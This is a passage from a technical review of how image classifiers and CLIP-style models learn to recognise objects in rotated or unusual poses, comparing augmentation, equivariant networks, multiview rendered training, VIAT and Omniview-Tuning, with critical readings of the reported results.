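The main argument for learning rotation from augmented data is convenience, which matters a lot. Augmentation works with any network. An equivariant network needs its own layers and usually has to be trained from scratch, so its users can't simply start from CLIP or another model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. The VMamba and REViT experiments all started from random weights on ImageNet or smaller datasets. An ordinary network with much better pretraining could quite possibly beat these equivariant networks on rotated photographs too, but none of the experiments tests that. Brehmer and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3, a prominent model of protein structure, uses an ordinary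 architecture with augmentation even though its problem has an exact rotational symmetry.

Ordinary networks, however, learn equivariance only approximately. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured how predictably the internal features of trained networks respond to shifts and quarter turns. Augmentation and smaller network size both increased equivariance, and convolutional networks learned more of it than vision transformers. In *Steerable Equivariant Representation Learning* (2023), a training objective that rewards equivariance reduced a ResNet-50's rotation-equivariance error from 1.04 to 0.50 and left accuracy unchanged at 75.2%. That error is still far above the near-zero values of networks with equivariance built in, but the method needs no special layers.

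An equivariant network looks like the best choice for someone training a new classifier for drone or microscope images. If someone already has a good classifier and occasionally gets sideways photographs, an angle finder like Tuggener and colleagues' is easier to add. In their tests, it reduced accuracy on upright images less than retraining with augmentation did.

For objects turned out of plane, built-in symmetry has worked well only when the network receives far more than one photograph. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) describes a network that takes up to 60 views rendered from all around each object. Turning the object by one of the designed rotations only reorders these views, so the rotation group acts on the input. On 3D models in arbitrary orientations, this network classified 91.1% correctly, compared with 80.0% for RotationNet, a strong competing network that also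 combines several views. On models in a standard orientation, it scored 94.7%, compared with RotationNet's 97.4%. Such a system could work in a factory with a ring of cameras, but not from a single phone photograph of an overturned bus.

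## Rendered-object experiments on how much pose variation training must contain

Networks learn to recognize unusual poses mainly for the classes they have seen in those poses. In experiments with rendered objects, training on some mugs from many sides helped the network recognize other mugs. It did little for kettles the network had only seen upright, and probably made them harder to recognize. Objects with few training views do gain some robustness, but mostly to in-plane rotation, which augmentation provides far more easily.

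### Training on part of a grid

With 3D models and a renderer, a researcher can render each object or class in the same set of poses. The researcher then trains a network on some combinations of object and pose and tests it on the others, such as kettles on their side.

With rendered objects, a researcher can make two pictures that differ only in pose, as in the rendered tests of the first section. The researcher also knows exactly which poses of each class the network has trained on, except for anything it saw in pretraining.

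Rendering leaves out dirt, wear, hands and most clutter, and free 3D models are often crude. Alcorn and colleagues bought higher-quality ones and matched 56 renders to real photographs of the same objects in the same poses. Inception-v3 gave both pictures the same label in 71% of the pairs. The renders in Ibrahim and colleagues' larger dataset are probably less realistic. Without training on them, CLIP named only 30% of the upright objects correctly, although poorly fitting class names may explain some of the errors.

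### One object per class

In the retraining test by Alcorn and colleagues, described in the first section, the network learned its 30 training objects but still misclassified 89.2% of random poses of seven new objects. That error rate is less surprising given that the training set had only one 3D object for each of 30 classes, with 1,300 renders of each in poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. The new objects belonged to seven of the same classes, so the network saw one school bus in strange poses, for example, and then had to recognize a different one.

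All the renders also had the same plain grey background, and their labels were 30 classes added to ImageNet's 1,000. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the network could use the grey background to narrow the answer to those 30 classes, then choose among them using something other than shape. Random guessing among 30 classes gives an error rate of 96.7%, so 89.2% is only a little better than guessing.

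Alcorn and colleagues expected that many more objects would help, but no large set of good 3D models existed to test this.

### Fifty objects per class

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the larger test, placing 50 objects from each of 54 classes in front of photographs. The objects came from 3D Warehouse, an online library of 3D models. They varied pose, position, size, lighting colour and background, first one at a time, then in pairs and then all together, which gave about 7 million images. A single number sets the pose, with 101 evenly spaced values when pose varies alone, so the tests cover only one path through the possible orientations.

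At first, the eleven networks trained only on upright renders. Their average pose gap, reported in the first section, was 42 points with a linear classifier on a frozen network and 50 after fine-tuning all the layers. The fine-tuned networks had much smaller gaps for other changes: 22 points for background, 20 for size, 6 for position and 3 for lighting colour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the size of the gap depends on how well pixel edits can imitate the change, which is easy for a shift or a tint but hard for a rotation in depth.

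Pretraining on more images helped the fine-tuned networks a little. Four of the network types came in two versions, one pretrained on 1.2 million photographs and the other on 14 million. After fine-tuning, average accuracy on varied poses was 32% for the smaller set and 38% for the larger. CLIP without any training on renders scored 16% on varied poses whether it was pretrained on 400 million captioned images or 2 billion.

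Ibrahim and colleagues then added pose variation to the training set in three ways. In the first, they varied the pose of every object, but only in some of its pictures, and they tested different shares of varied pictures. The pose gap shrank as the share rose, but it was still large when half of each object's pictures showed varied poses.

In the second, only some of the objects varied, and the network saw the rest upright. These are averages over the eleven fine-tuned networks, calculated from their individual results:

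| Training objects shown in varied poses | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, varied poses | Pose gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.7% | 32.7% | 50.0 |
| 5% | 86.2% | 35.5% | 50.7 |
| 25% | 82.7% | 57.5% | 25.1 |
| 50% | 81.1% | 63.8% | 17.4 |
| 75% | 79.6% | 66.9% | 12.8 |
| 95% | 72.8% | 68.7% | 4.0 |

Robustness spreads between objects of the same class once training shows enough of them in varied poses. Varying the poses of a quarter of the objects produced 25 of the 36 points gained on varied poses.

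The nearly closed gap in the last row is partly the misleading kind of improvement described in the first section. Between 75% and 95%, the gap shrank by about 9 points, 7 of them because accuracy on upright objects fell. The size of that loss is uncertain because the upright test was apparently small. Nearly all the upright scores are multiples of 1/54, which suggests one picture per class, so the fall from 86% to 73% would be about seven pictures. Still, ten of the eleven networks got worse over that range and the other stayed the same.

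Ibrahim and colleagues warn that varying only a few training objects can do harm. Their results support this for position and lighting colour. When 5% of the training objects appeared in varied positions, average accuracy on shifted objects fell from 76% to 45%. For lighting colour, it fell from 79% to 48%. For pose, accuracy rose slightly, from 33% to 35%. The networks were already bad at unusual poses, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

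### Classes that never turn in training

The third way is the most relevant to anyone planning to collect multiview data. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 27 of the 54 classes at random and varied the pose of half the objects in each. The network saw the other 27 classes only upright. The average pose gap was 60 points after fine-tuning and 50 with a linear classifier.

The 60-point gap with partial coverage doesn't show that the pose problem got worse than it was with no variation, when the gap was 50 points, because the two gaps measure different things. The earlier gap is accuracy on upright objects minus accuracy on varied poses. The new one is accuracy on the classes that varied in training minus accuracy on the classes that didn't, so it grows whenever the first group improves, even if the second doesn't change. If the varied classes had gone from 33% to 93% while the others stayed at 33%,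 the gap would also be 60 points, although accuracy had fallen for neither group. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that partial coverage made the problem worse because the average gap over all five factors rose from 20 points to 50, but that comparison also mixes the two measures.

Varying the lighting for only some classes did harm the others. When trained without any variation, the fine-tuned networks scored about 79% on objects in coloured light. In the half-and-half test, the classes with varied lighting scored 50 points higher than those without. No group can score above 100%, so the classes without varied lighting scored at most 50%, a loss of at least 29 points. The same calculation for position gives a loss of at least 22 points.

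For pose, it only shows that the classes without variation scored 40% or less, which does not prove harm. Some harm is likely for pose too, because no harm would require about 93% accuracy on varied poses for the other classes, and the best average in the table above is 69%.

This may happen because the network learns a shortcut. If the training images show mugs rotated but kettles always upright, every sideways object is a mug, so the network can use the pose as evidence for "mug". Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) found this behaviour in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, where they trained networks on photographs and applied a change, such as blur or rotation, to only some of the categories. When very few categories had changed pictures, accuracy on those pictures was close to 100%, because the change alone nearly identified the category. The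 networks mostly mistook changed pictures from the other categories for one of the categories they had seen changed.

As Zaidi and colleagues applied the change to more categories, accuracy on the remaining categories rose. It rose a lot for blur, but only by a few percentage points for in-plane rotation, which they tested on photographs of faces. They suggest that rotation is harder because it rearranges parts of the picture over long distances, while blur acts locally.

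In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern when classes differed in size. Networks were much less invariant on classes with few examples than on large ones, even when training compensated for the imbalance. Changes such as new lighting affect all classes in the same way, so a network that had learned a general rule could have applied it to the small classes too.

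Similarity between classes helps only when it is very high. Ibrahim and colleagues used the meanings of class names to measure how close each class without variation was to its nearest varied class. The gap was smaller for very similar classes and larger for very dissimilar ones, with little difference in between. This fits the theory of partial coverage in the section on mathematics, in which a network interpolates between similar pictures but doesn't transfer the symmetry itself. However, the meaning of a name is only a rough guide to how an object looks, so a measure of visual similarity might show a clearer trend.

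For a fixed number of varied objects, spreading them over all the classes is almost certainly better than concentrating them in half the classes. Varying a quarter of the objects across all the classes gave 57.5% accuracy on varied poses. Varying half the objects in half the classes takes the same number of varied objects, but the varied classes would have to score about 88% for the average over all the classes to match that accuracy. That is higher than the average upright accuracy in any row of the table.

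### Mixing classes and viewpoints evenly

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They trained networks to name an object's category and viewpoint, and left some combinations out of the training data. For example, a network might see a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side, and then have to recognize a Thunderbird from the side.

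One of Madan and colleagues' datasets has 15,000 realistic renders of five car models in city streets. Another has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions, so the findings don't depend on a renderer. They increased the number of combinations of category and viewpoint in training while keeping the number of images fixed, so each combination got fewer images. Accuracy on the missing combinations rose substantially, and accuracy on the familiar ones fell somewhat. Accuracy on the missing combinations still rose when they started with the closest views and added increasingly distant ones, so the gain can't be explained just by training on views closer to the missing ones.

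The main difference from the half-and-half test is probably that Madan and colleagues showed the same number of categories at every viewpoint, so no viewpoint belonged only to a favoured group. A network can still use viewpoint as a shortcut to rule out some categories. With six categories and six views, each view leaves two possible categories if every category appears in two views, and five if every category appears in five. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the shortcut getting weaker.

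The range of poses was also mild, since the vehicles were all upright and were viewed from different directions around them. The main scores combine category and viewpoint accuracy, and category accuracy alone didn't rise at every step.

To find out why diversity helped, Madan and colleagues looked at single neurons in the last convolutional layer. They calculated each neuron's average activity for every combination of category and viewpoint, scaled from 0 to 1. A neuron's selectivity compares its average activity for its preferred category, $\hat{a}$, with its average for the rest, $\bar{a}$. Its invariance depends on how much its activity for the preferred category varies between viewpoints. The specialization score combines the two:

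$$S = \frac{\hat{a}-\bar{a}}{\hat{a}+\bar{a}} \qquad I = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}) \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,I}$$

Suppose a neuron's activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 over the viewpoints and averages 0.9, and its activity for other cars averages 0.1. Then $S$, $I$ and $\Gamma$ are all 0.8. A neuron that responds fully to the Thunderbird from the front and not at all from the side has an invariance of 0, so its score is 0 however selective it is.

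The typical score rose as training included more combinations, and so did accuracy on the missing ones. Training separate networks for category and viewpoint gave a higher typical score and much better accuracy on missing combinations than training one network for both. This was true even when the separate networks had an eighth as many neurons as the shared network. A shared network has to keep information about viewpoint, which makes it harder for the network to ignore viewpoint when recognizing category. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this problem because it isn't trained to identify viewpoint.

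### Which new orientations a network can handle

Average accuracy does not show which poses improve. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy separately for each part of the full range of 3D orientations. In each experiment, the network had to identify individual objects from a set of 50, such as 50 aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation during training. The others appeared only in a narrow band of orientations, for example turning fully about one axis but hardly at all about the other two. The total number of training images stayed at 200,000.

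The more objects the network saw from every side, the better it recognized the other objects outside their band. But the improvement covered only certain orientations. Cooper and colleagues predicted which ones from the turn that leads from the nearest training orientation to the new one. Any change of orientation is equivalent to a single turn by an angle $\varphi$ about some axis $e$. If $c$ is the camera's line of sight, two of the quantities in their model are

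$$A = 1 - \frac{\varphi}{\pi} \qquad E = |c \cdot e|$$

$A$ is high for small turns (0.9 for an 18-degree turn). $E$ is 1 for an in-plane rotation and 0 for a turn about an axis perpendicular to the line of sight. A third part of the model covers views with nearly the same outline, such as an aeroplane seen from the front and from behind. The model's predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with measured accuracy in every condition.

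The growth in accuracy came mainly from in-plane rotations. Accuracy on the orientations that the model classed as out of reach stayed at or below chance (2% in most experiments), even with 40 of the 50 objects seen from all sides. The shortcut may be why accuracy sometimes fell below chance, since only the fully seen objects had appeared in those orientations. Convolutional networks and a vision transformer gave similar results, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't change the pattern much.

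This result is discouraging for multiview training, because the networks transfer little from fully seen objects to the others beyond what augmentation already provides. When Cooper and colleagues added random in-plane rotation to all the training images, accuracy became high on the orientations that such rotation can reach but stayed at or below chance on the rest.

This task was harder than ordinary classification because the network had to identify which of 50 similar aeroplanes it was shown, rather than just label it "aeroplane". With class labels, the failure at out-of-plane turns would probably be less complete.

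They propose that neurons detect features shared by several objects, such as a type of wing. Training on the fully seen aeroplanes would teach a neuron to respond to that wing at many orientations. This would help the network recognise another aeroplane with a similar wing, even at orientations in which it has never seen that aeroplane.

To test this, Cooper and colleagues recorded neurons in the next-to-last layer and scored how similar each one's activity was in familiar and new orientations. For activities $a$ and $b$, the score is $1 - |a-b|/(a+b)$, so 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.86. They counted only strongly active neurons, since a neuron that never responds is invariant but doesn't help recognition. For partially seen objects, the score was higher in the orientations the network could handle, and it rose with accuracy. It was also usually within about 0.1 of the score for fully seen objects,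 as expected if the invariance spreads from one group to the other. These are correlations, and other mechanisms could produce them.

The network recognized the fully seen objects almost perfectly in every orientation, even those where its neurons were not very invariant. It had apparently learned different views of the same object separately. If multiview training mostly works this way for out-of-plane poses, it will fix pose failures for the objects and classes it covers and do little for others.

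### Comparing two pictures instead of naming one

Biscione and Bowers (2021) found much stronger transfer to new classes in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*. They rendered objects without texture on a black background, from 90 viewpoints each. They trained convolutional networks on ten classes, such as benches and bottles, and tested them on ten others, such as chairs and guitars. As few as 50 training objects were enough for strong invariance on the new classes.

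The test, though, was to match pictures of the same object, not to name the chair. In one version, the researchers used the network's internal features to pick which of five pictures showed the same object as a target picture. Another network learned directly to judge whether two pictures showed the same object. On new classes, this second network was over 90% correct for shifts, in-plane rotations and changes of size or lighting, but less accurate for changes of viewpoint. On photographs of real objects, its accuracy fell by about 16 points for viewpoint and about 4 for the other changes.

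These results can both be true. A network's features may be similar enough across views to match a sideways kettle with an upright one, while its final layer still classifies the sideways kettle as a mug because only mugs appeared rotated in training. If so, a system that compares a new picture with stored examples would need fewer classes shown from many views in training than an ordinary classifier would. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) also found that invariance is important when a network is applied to new objects. With flat images, accuracy depended more on which changes the network had learned to ignore than on the amount of training data, the architecture or the similarity of the classes.

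### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the half-and-half test on the large vision models of 2025 and 2026. The closest recent result is from *Domain Generalizable Adaptation of 3D Vision-Language Models via Regularized Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested models that take a point cloud and rendered views of it as input. With one view per object, accuracy on the classes used in fine-tuning and on new classes differed by only 0.2 points. With five views, accuracy rose to 80.6% on the fine-tuned classes but fell to 70.3% on the new ones. The paper attributes this to the model memorizing details of particular views. So extra views of some classes can still lower accuracy on others in a recent model, although this model also received the whole 3D shape.

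*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests how well pretrained models mark out an object's pixels in real photographs taken from viewpoints missing from a reference set. It does not test whether they can classify the object.

### An estimate for 1,000 classes

The fine-tuned results of Ibrahim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many classes in a 1,000-class problem would need multiview data. Accuracy on varied poses was 33% with no variation and 64% when half the objects in every class varied, so full coverage gains 31 points. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

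- A problem with 1,000 classes behaves like one with 54, and unusual poses are equally common in every class.
- A covered class has 25 objects in varied poses and scores 64% on such poses, however many other classes are covered.
- An uncovered class either stays at 33%, with no transfer and no harm, or falls to 4%, which is 60 points below the covered classes.

If a share $p$ of the classes is covered and the uncovered ones score $u$, average accuracy on varied poses is $64p + u(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives the number of classes to cover:

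| Goal | Uncovered classes stay at 33% | Uncovered classes fall to 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the full gain | 500 | about 740 |
| 90% of the full gain | 900 | about 950 |

In the pessimistic case, covering fewer than about 480 classes would be worse than covering none. That case is probably too pessimistic, because covered classes can score above 64% when only they appear in unusual poses. Both columns also leave out transfer between very similar classes. If 200 of the 1,000 classes, such as closely related dog breeds, could get the benefit of coverage from a similar covered class, reaching the 90% goal would require covering about 700 to 750 classes.

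Either way, most classes need their own data. Covering 900 classes with 25 objects each takes 22,500 3D models. At 101 poses per model, that is 2.3 million renders, nearly twice the number of photographs in ImageNet's main training set. Finding enough good models is harder than rendering them, since Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 and found only 30 good enough. Using 12 or 13 objects per class would halve the number of models and, judging by the 25% row of the earlier table, keep about four fifths of the gain.

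## Fine-tuning on many views, tested on other datasets

Fine-tuning a network on many views of many objects makes it much better at recognizing new rendered objects from bad angles, but most of the improvement disappears on photographs. One method raised a standard network's accuracy by 51 percentage points on rendered objects but by only 1.5 points on the photographs in ObjectNet. The gains from a later method for vision-language models carried over better to photographs for some models, but the method lowered accuracy on drawings and very small pictures.

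### Training on the worst views

When a network trains on random views of an object, it already handles many of them. Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, instead concentrates on the views where the network currently does worst.

The 3D data come from IM3D, a set of 1,000 realistic 3D models that they built for this purpose, with ten objects in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine objects per class and kept the tenth for testing. Starting from a classifier already trained on photographs, the procedure has four steps:

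1. For each object, the software trains a neural radiance field on pictures taken from the upper hemisphere around it.
2. A search looks for camera settings that give the classifier a high loss. It returns a distribution that covers several bad regions.
3. The software draws camera settings from this distribution, renders the pictures and mixes them with ordinary ImageNet photographs, at a ratio of 1 to 32.
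4. The classifier trains on the mixture. The search then updates the distribution for one object in each class, and the cycle repeats for 60 passes.

In symbols, training solves

$$\min_{W} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{p(v_i)} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\big[L(f_W(R(v_i)), y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p(v_i)) \Big]$$

The expression after the sum is the ViewFool search from the first section, applied to each of the $N$ training objects. The minimization then adjusts the classifier's weights $W$ to reduce the loss on the views the search finds.

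ViewFool describes the bad views with a single bell curve, which can cover only one region. A classifier's loss usually has several peaks as the camera moves around an object, so VIAT's search, GMVFool, combines up to 15 bell curves. Objects of the same class, such as sofas, also tend to have similar bad views. About half the time, VIAT therefore samples an object's training views from the distribution of another object in its class, which keeps the views varied in the later passes.

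The new search, GMVFool, is also much faster than ViewFool. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that ViewFool takes 8 hours per object on one graphics chip and GMVFool takes 3 minutes. At those speeds, searching all 900 training objects once would take 300 days with ViewFool and about two days with GMVFool.

VIAT's training pictures come from the upper hemisphere, so they include no proper views of an object's underside, such as a mug seen from directly below or an overturned bus with its wheels towards the camera.

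### Where the gain on rendered objects comes from

Ruan and colleagues compared VIAT with two simpler ways of using the same 3D objects. One adds renders only from the views that are common in ImageNet, such as hot dogs from above. The other adds renders from random views. The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 100 classes and on views that GMVFool found for the rendered objects:

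| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, adversarial views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Plus renders from usual views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Plus renders from random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT cost almost nothing on ordinary photographs, probably because they made up nearly all of the training mixture.

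Comparing the rows also gives a rough split of the gain. For ResNet-50, renders from usual views added 10 points, mostly because the model got used to rendered pictures. Switching to random views added 14 points, and searching for the worst views added another 26. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the same steps added 17, 21 and 16 points. The search produced about half of the gain for ResNet-50 but less than a third for the transformer, which got most of its gain without it.

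This test favours VIAT, because the test views come from the same kind of search as its training views. VIAT's lead over random renders would probably be smaller on randomly chosen views of the same objects. The exact design of the search mattered less, since ResNet-50 still reached 58.8% on the GMVFool views when VIAT used ViewFool as its search.

Adapting to rendered images may also explain more of the gain than the 10 points suggest. In their longer paper, Ruan and colleagues test classifiers near an object's usual view. Their method, ViewRS, moves the camera slightly from that view at random 1,000 times and averages the classifier's answers. If one label leads by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that the averaged answer stays the same for all camera moves within a certain radius. On the IM3D test objects, VIAT raised certified accuracy from 41% to 77% for ResNet-50 and from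 78% to 94% for ViT-B/16.

Those nudges are small. At a radius of 0.1, close to what ResNet-50 achieved before VIAT, they change one angle by at most 18 degrees and the others by at most 3 and 7 degrees. A 36-point improvement so close to the usual view can't come mainly from learning about unusual poses. ResNet-50 apparently had trouble with these renders from any direction, and VIAT fixed much of that too.

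The gain on new objects is still far larger than Alcorn and colleagues achieved with one training object per class, where the error rate on held-out objects stayed at 89%. With nine objects per class, even random renders lowered ResNet-50's error rate on adversarial views to 66%. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the larger number of objects per class is a likely reason for the larger gain.

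### The same network on outside data

Ruan and colleagues then tested the ResNet-50 networks on other datasets, using the classes that overlap with their 100:

| Test | Contents | Photographs only | Plus random renders | VIAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in assigned poses | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| MIRO | Real objects photographed from all around | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |
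| CO3D | Frames from videos that circle real objects | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| OOWL | Real objects from several directions | 51.4% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| ImageNet-V | Rendered adversarial views | 28.2% | 32.8% | 39.0% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier network got wrong | 19.0% | 18.7% | 20.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other depictions | 45.1% | 45.1% | 46.5% |

On ObjectNet, random renders made no real difference, and VIAT gained 1.5 points. That small gain may have little to do with pose, since VIAT gained about as much on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which don't mainly test pose.

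Most of VIAT's improvement on renders failed to carry over to ObjectNet. A worst-case gain should shrink on an ordinary test, because most photographs don't show the worst view, but this can't explain so large a difference. If VIAT improved accuracy on badly posed photographs by 50 points, as it did on renders, a gain of 1.5 points would mean that only 3% of ObjectNet's photographs show such a pose. Bad poses must be much more common than that, because ObjectNet's makers assigned the rotations at random.

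One likely reason is that a photograph can be hard in several ways at once. Learning to recognize tipped mugs won't help a network that can't find the mug among ObjectNet's clutter. Another is that VIAT covered a narrower range of poses. Workers photographed ObjectNet's objects upside down and on their sides, while VIAT's cameras stayed above upright objects and could turn only 30 degrees either way about one of the axes. Nine clean 3D models per class also cover little of the variety in real kitchens.

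No experiment separates these explanations, but the MIRO result offers some evidence. MIRO shows real objects against plain backgrounds, from directions all around a sphere. VIAT gained 8.5 points there and random renders gained only 1.4, so most of the improvement came from searching for bad views. Learning from renders can therefore help with real objects when the background is simple and unusual views are common. CO3D and OOWL cover a narrower range of views, which leaves less for VIAT to fix.

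Gains on Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects in natural settings, were also modest. Accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.9% on cameras, from 60.2% to 63.4% on computers and from 97.7% to 99.1% on mugs. On chairs, it started at only 38.8% and rose by less than 1 point.

All these tests use classes for which VIAT had 3D models, so they don't show whether other classes would benefit. The rendered-object experiments suggest that they mostly wouldn't.

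### ImageNet-V+ and its overlap with the training objects

VIAT's most impressive scores are on ImageNet-V+, which has about 100,000 adversarial views. After VIAT, ViT-B/16's score rose from 11.8% to 75.5% and Swin-B's from 24.0% to 79.3%. The best of 40 networks without VIAT reached 29.4%.

That comparison isn't fair, because a VIAT network has trained on bad views of most of the objects in the test and the 40 other networks have not. VIAT trains on nine tenths of IM3D, and Ruan and colleagues explain in the longer paper that the ImageNet-V+ images show the 1,000 objects in IM3D.

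The overlap doesn't prove that networks scored well because they memorized objects. After VIAT, ResNet-50 reached only 31.3% on ImageNet-V+, compared with 59.6% in the test on held-out objects. The two tests differ in other ways, including the network that guided the search, which was ViT-B/16 for ImageNet-V+. But because of the overlap, the full benchmark can't measure how well VIAT generalizes to new objects. Scoring VIAT networks only on the 100 held-out objects would be a simple fix and should leave about 10,000 images.

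The same problem affects any later method that trains on IM3D.

### Omniview-Tuning for vision-language models

CLIP and similar models convert a picture into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and convert the name of each possible class into another. They pick the class whose embedding is closest to the picture's, so they don't need a fixed list of classes. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes such models so that different views of an object get similar embeddings.

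They first built MVCap, a set of 4.6 million captioned views of about 95,000 objects in 1,600 categories. Just over half the pictures are renders, 100 for each of 24,495 virtual objects. The rest are frames from videos of real objects. The captions were written by another model, InstructBLIP, which too misidentified objects from odd angles and called one couch a bed in some views, so the researchers put the correct category in its instructions.

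Training uses the usual CLIP loss, which is low when each picture's embedding is closer to its own caption than to other captions. Omniview-Tuning adds a term for the views that lie far from the rest. Leaving out a margin term, the objective is

$$\min \; L_{\text{caption}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in O_i} d(z_{ij}, c_i)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the embedding of view $j$ of object $i$, and $c_i$ is an average over the object's views that gives more weight to views with close neighbours. $O_i$ contains the outliers, which are the five views farthest from $c_i$, and $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. If most pictures of a mug have similar embeddings but a picture from above has a very different one, training moves that embedding towards the others. Comparing all pairs among 100 views would require computing 4,950 distances per object, but this term needs only five once the outliers are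 known.

Fine-tuning keeps the original weights frozen to preserve what the model has already learned. It trains only small matrices added to the image encoder and an extra module whose output makes up a tenth of the final embedding. In the smallest version of CLIP tested, these contain 6.6 million trainable parameters out of 151 million.

The method also takes less compute than VIAT because it needs no radiance fields. One cycle of finding outliers and training on them took about 12 GPU-hours for the smaller models and 60 for the largest. Ruan and colleagues say VIAT takes around 400 GPU-hours for ResNet-50, with only 1,000 objects.

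### Gains on new views and losses elsewhere

Ruan and colleagues tested two openly available versions of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have about the same number of parameters but cut the picture into larger or smaller patches, and ViT-L/14 is nearly three times as large. The four viewpoint tests are ImageNet-V, ImageNet-V+, MIRO and OOD-CV-Pose, which contains photographs of objects in unusual poses. The changes below are in percentage points, and the column without ImageNet-V+ is calculated from the individual scores:

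| Model | Four viewpoint tests | Without ImageNet-V+ | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | +9.6 | +5.3 | −10.8 | −10.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | +10.2 | +7.8 | −8.0 | −7.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | +8.9 | +6.4 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/32 | +5.9 | +3.2 | −5.9 | −14.2 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 | +6.9 | +4.2 | −5.0 | −11.2 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | +1.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −4.8 |

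The average should exclude ImageNet-V+ because MVCap includes objects from IM3D, so the models trained on objects that also appear in that test. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 gained 22.4 points on ImageNet-V+ but only 7.5 on the smaller ImageNet-V.

The losses are large for the smaller models. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 fell from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R. Ruan and colleagues describe the sacrifice as minimal, at 2.6 points averaged over five tests of changes other than viewpoint. In that average, an 8-point rise on ImageNet-O offset much of the fall on ImageNet-R. Over all twelve tests, this model's average accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but without ImageNet-V+ it fell by 0.6.

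The strongest support for the method comes from OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which improved from 52.4% to 57.3% on OOD-CV-Pose and from 42.3% to 50.0% on MIRO. Its average over the eleven tests without ImageNet-V+ rose by 2 points. These gains are on pictures of real objects and are better evidence than VIAT's result on ObjectNet that multiview training can carry over to other datasets. The real video frames in MVCap may have helped, but no experiment tested training without them.

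Omniview-Tuning had its worst results with MetaCLIP ViT-L/14. The model gained 9.0 points on ImageNet-V+ and 2.0 on ImageNet-V, which are renders, but fell from 58.9% to 57.0% on OOD-CV-Pose and from 48.1% to 46.4% on MIRO, which are photographs. Before fine-tuning, it was already better than the fine-tuned OpenCLIP of the same size on OOD-CV-Pose and only 2 points behind it on MIRO, so starting from a better pretrained model helped about as much as Omniview-Tuning.

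The larger models lost less accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, which suggests that a big model can learn new views without forgetting as much. But part of the difference may come from shorter fine-tuning, because the larger models processed about 5 million pictures each, compared with 18 to 20 million for the smaller ones. Size also doesn't explain why ViT-B/16 lost less than ViT-B/32.

### What the alignment contributes

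The added alignment term seems to reduce forgetting rather than cause it. When Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 with the caption loss alone, the model gained 2.6 points on the viewpoint tests and lost 2.5 on ordinary ones. Adding the extra module raised the viewpoint gain to 4.1 points. Adding the alignment term as well raised it to 8.9 points and reduced the drop on ordinary tests to 0.1. So the forgetting probably comes from fine-tuning on a narrower set of pictures than the original training set, and simply adding captioned multiview pictures is a poor way to use them.

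Aligning views at all matters more than choosing the most extreme ones. With OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, picking views at random rather than choosing the most extreme lowered average accuracy on the viewpoint tests by about 1 point, from 52.6% to 51.5%. In VIAT, searching for views added 16 to 26 points, but VIAT used far fewer objects and was tested only on views found by search.

Ruan and colleagues also put the fine-tuned CLIP into LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP to process pictures and then describes them. They counted a description as correct if it named the right category or something close to it. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 41.0% on ImageNet-V+, but only from 58.7% to 59.1% on the photographs of OOD-CV-Pose. Two versions of CLIP trained to resist pixel attacks did much worse on those photographs, at 49.2% and 50.8%. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding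 that training against pixel attacks doesn't protect against rotation.

### Robots with a moved camera

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. It must locate objects as well as recognize them, so moving the camera can make it fail even if it recognizes every object. Success rates on tests with a moved camera therefore aren't comparable with classification accuracy, but they show how well multiview data work compared with other ways of handling a new viewpoint.

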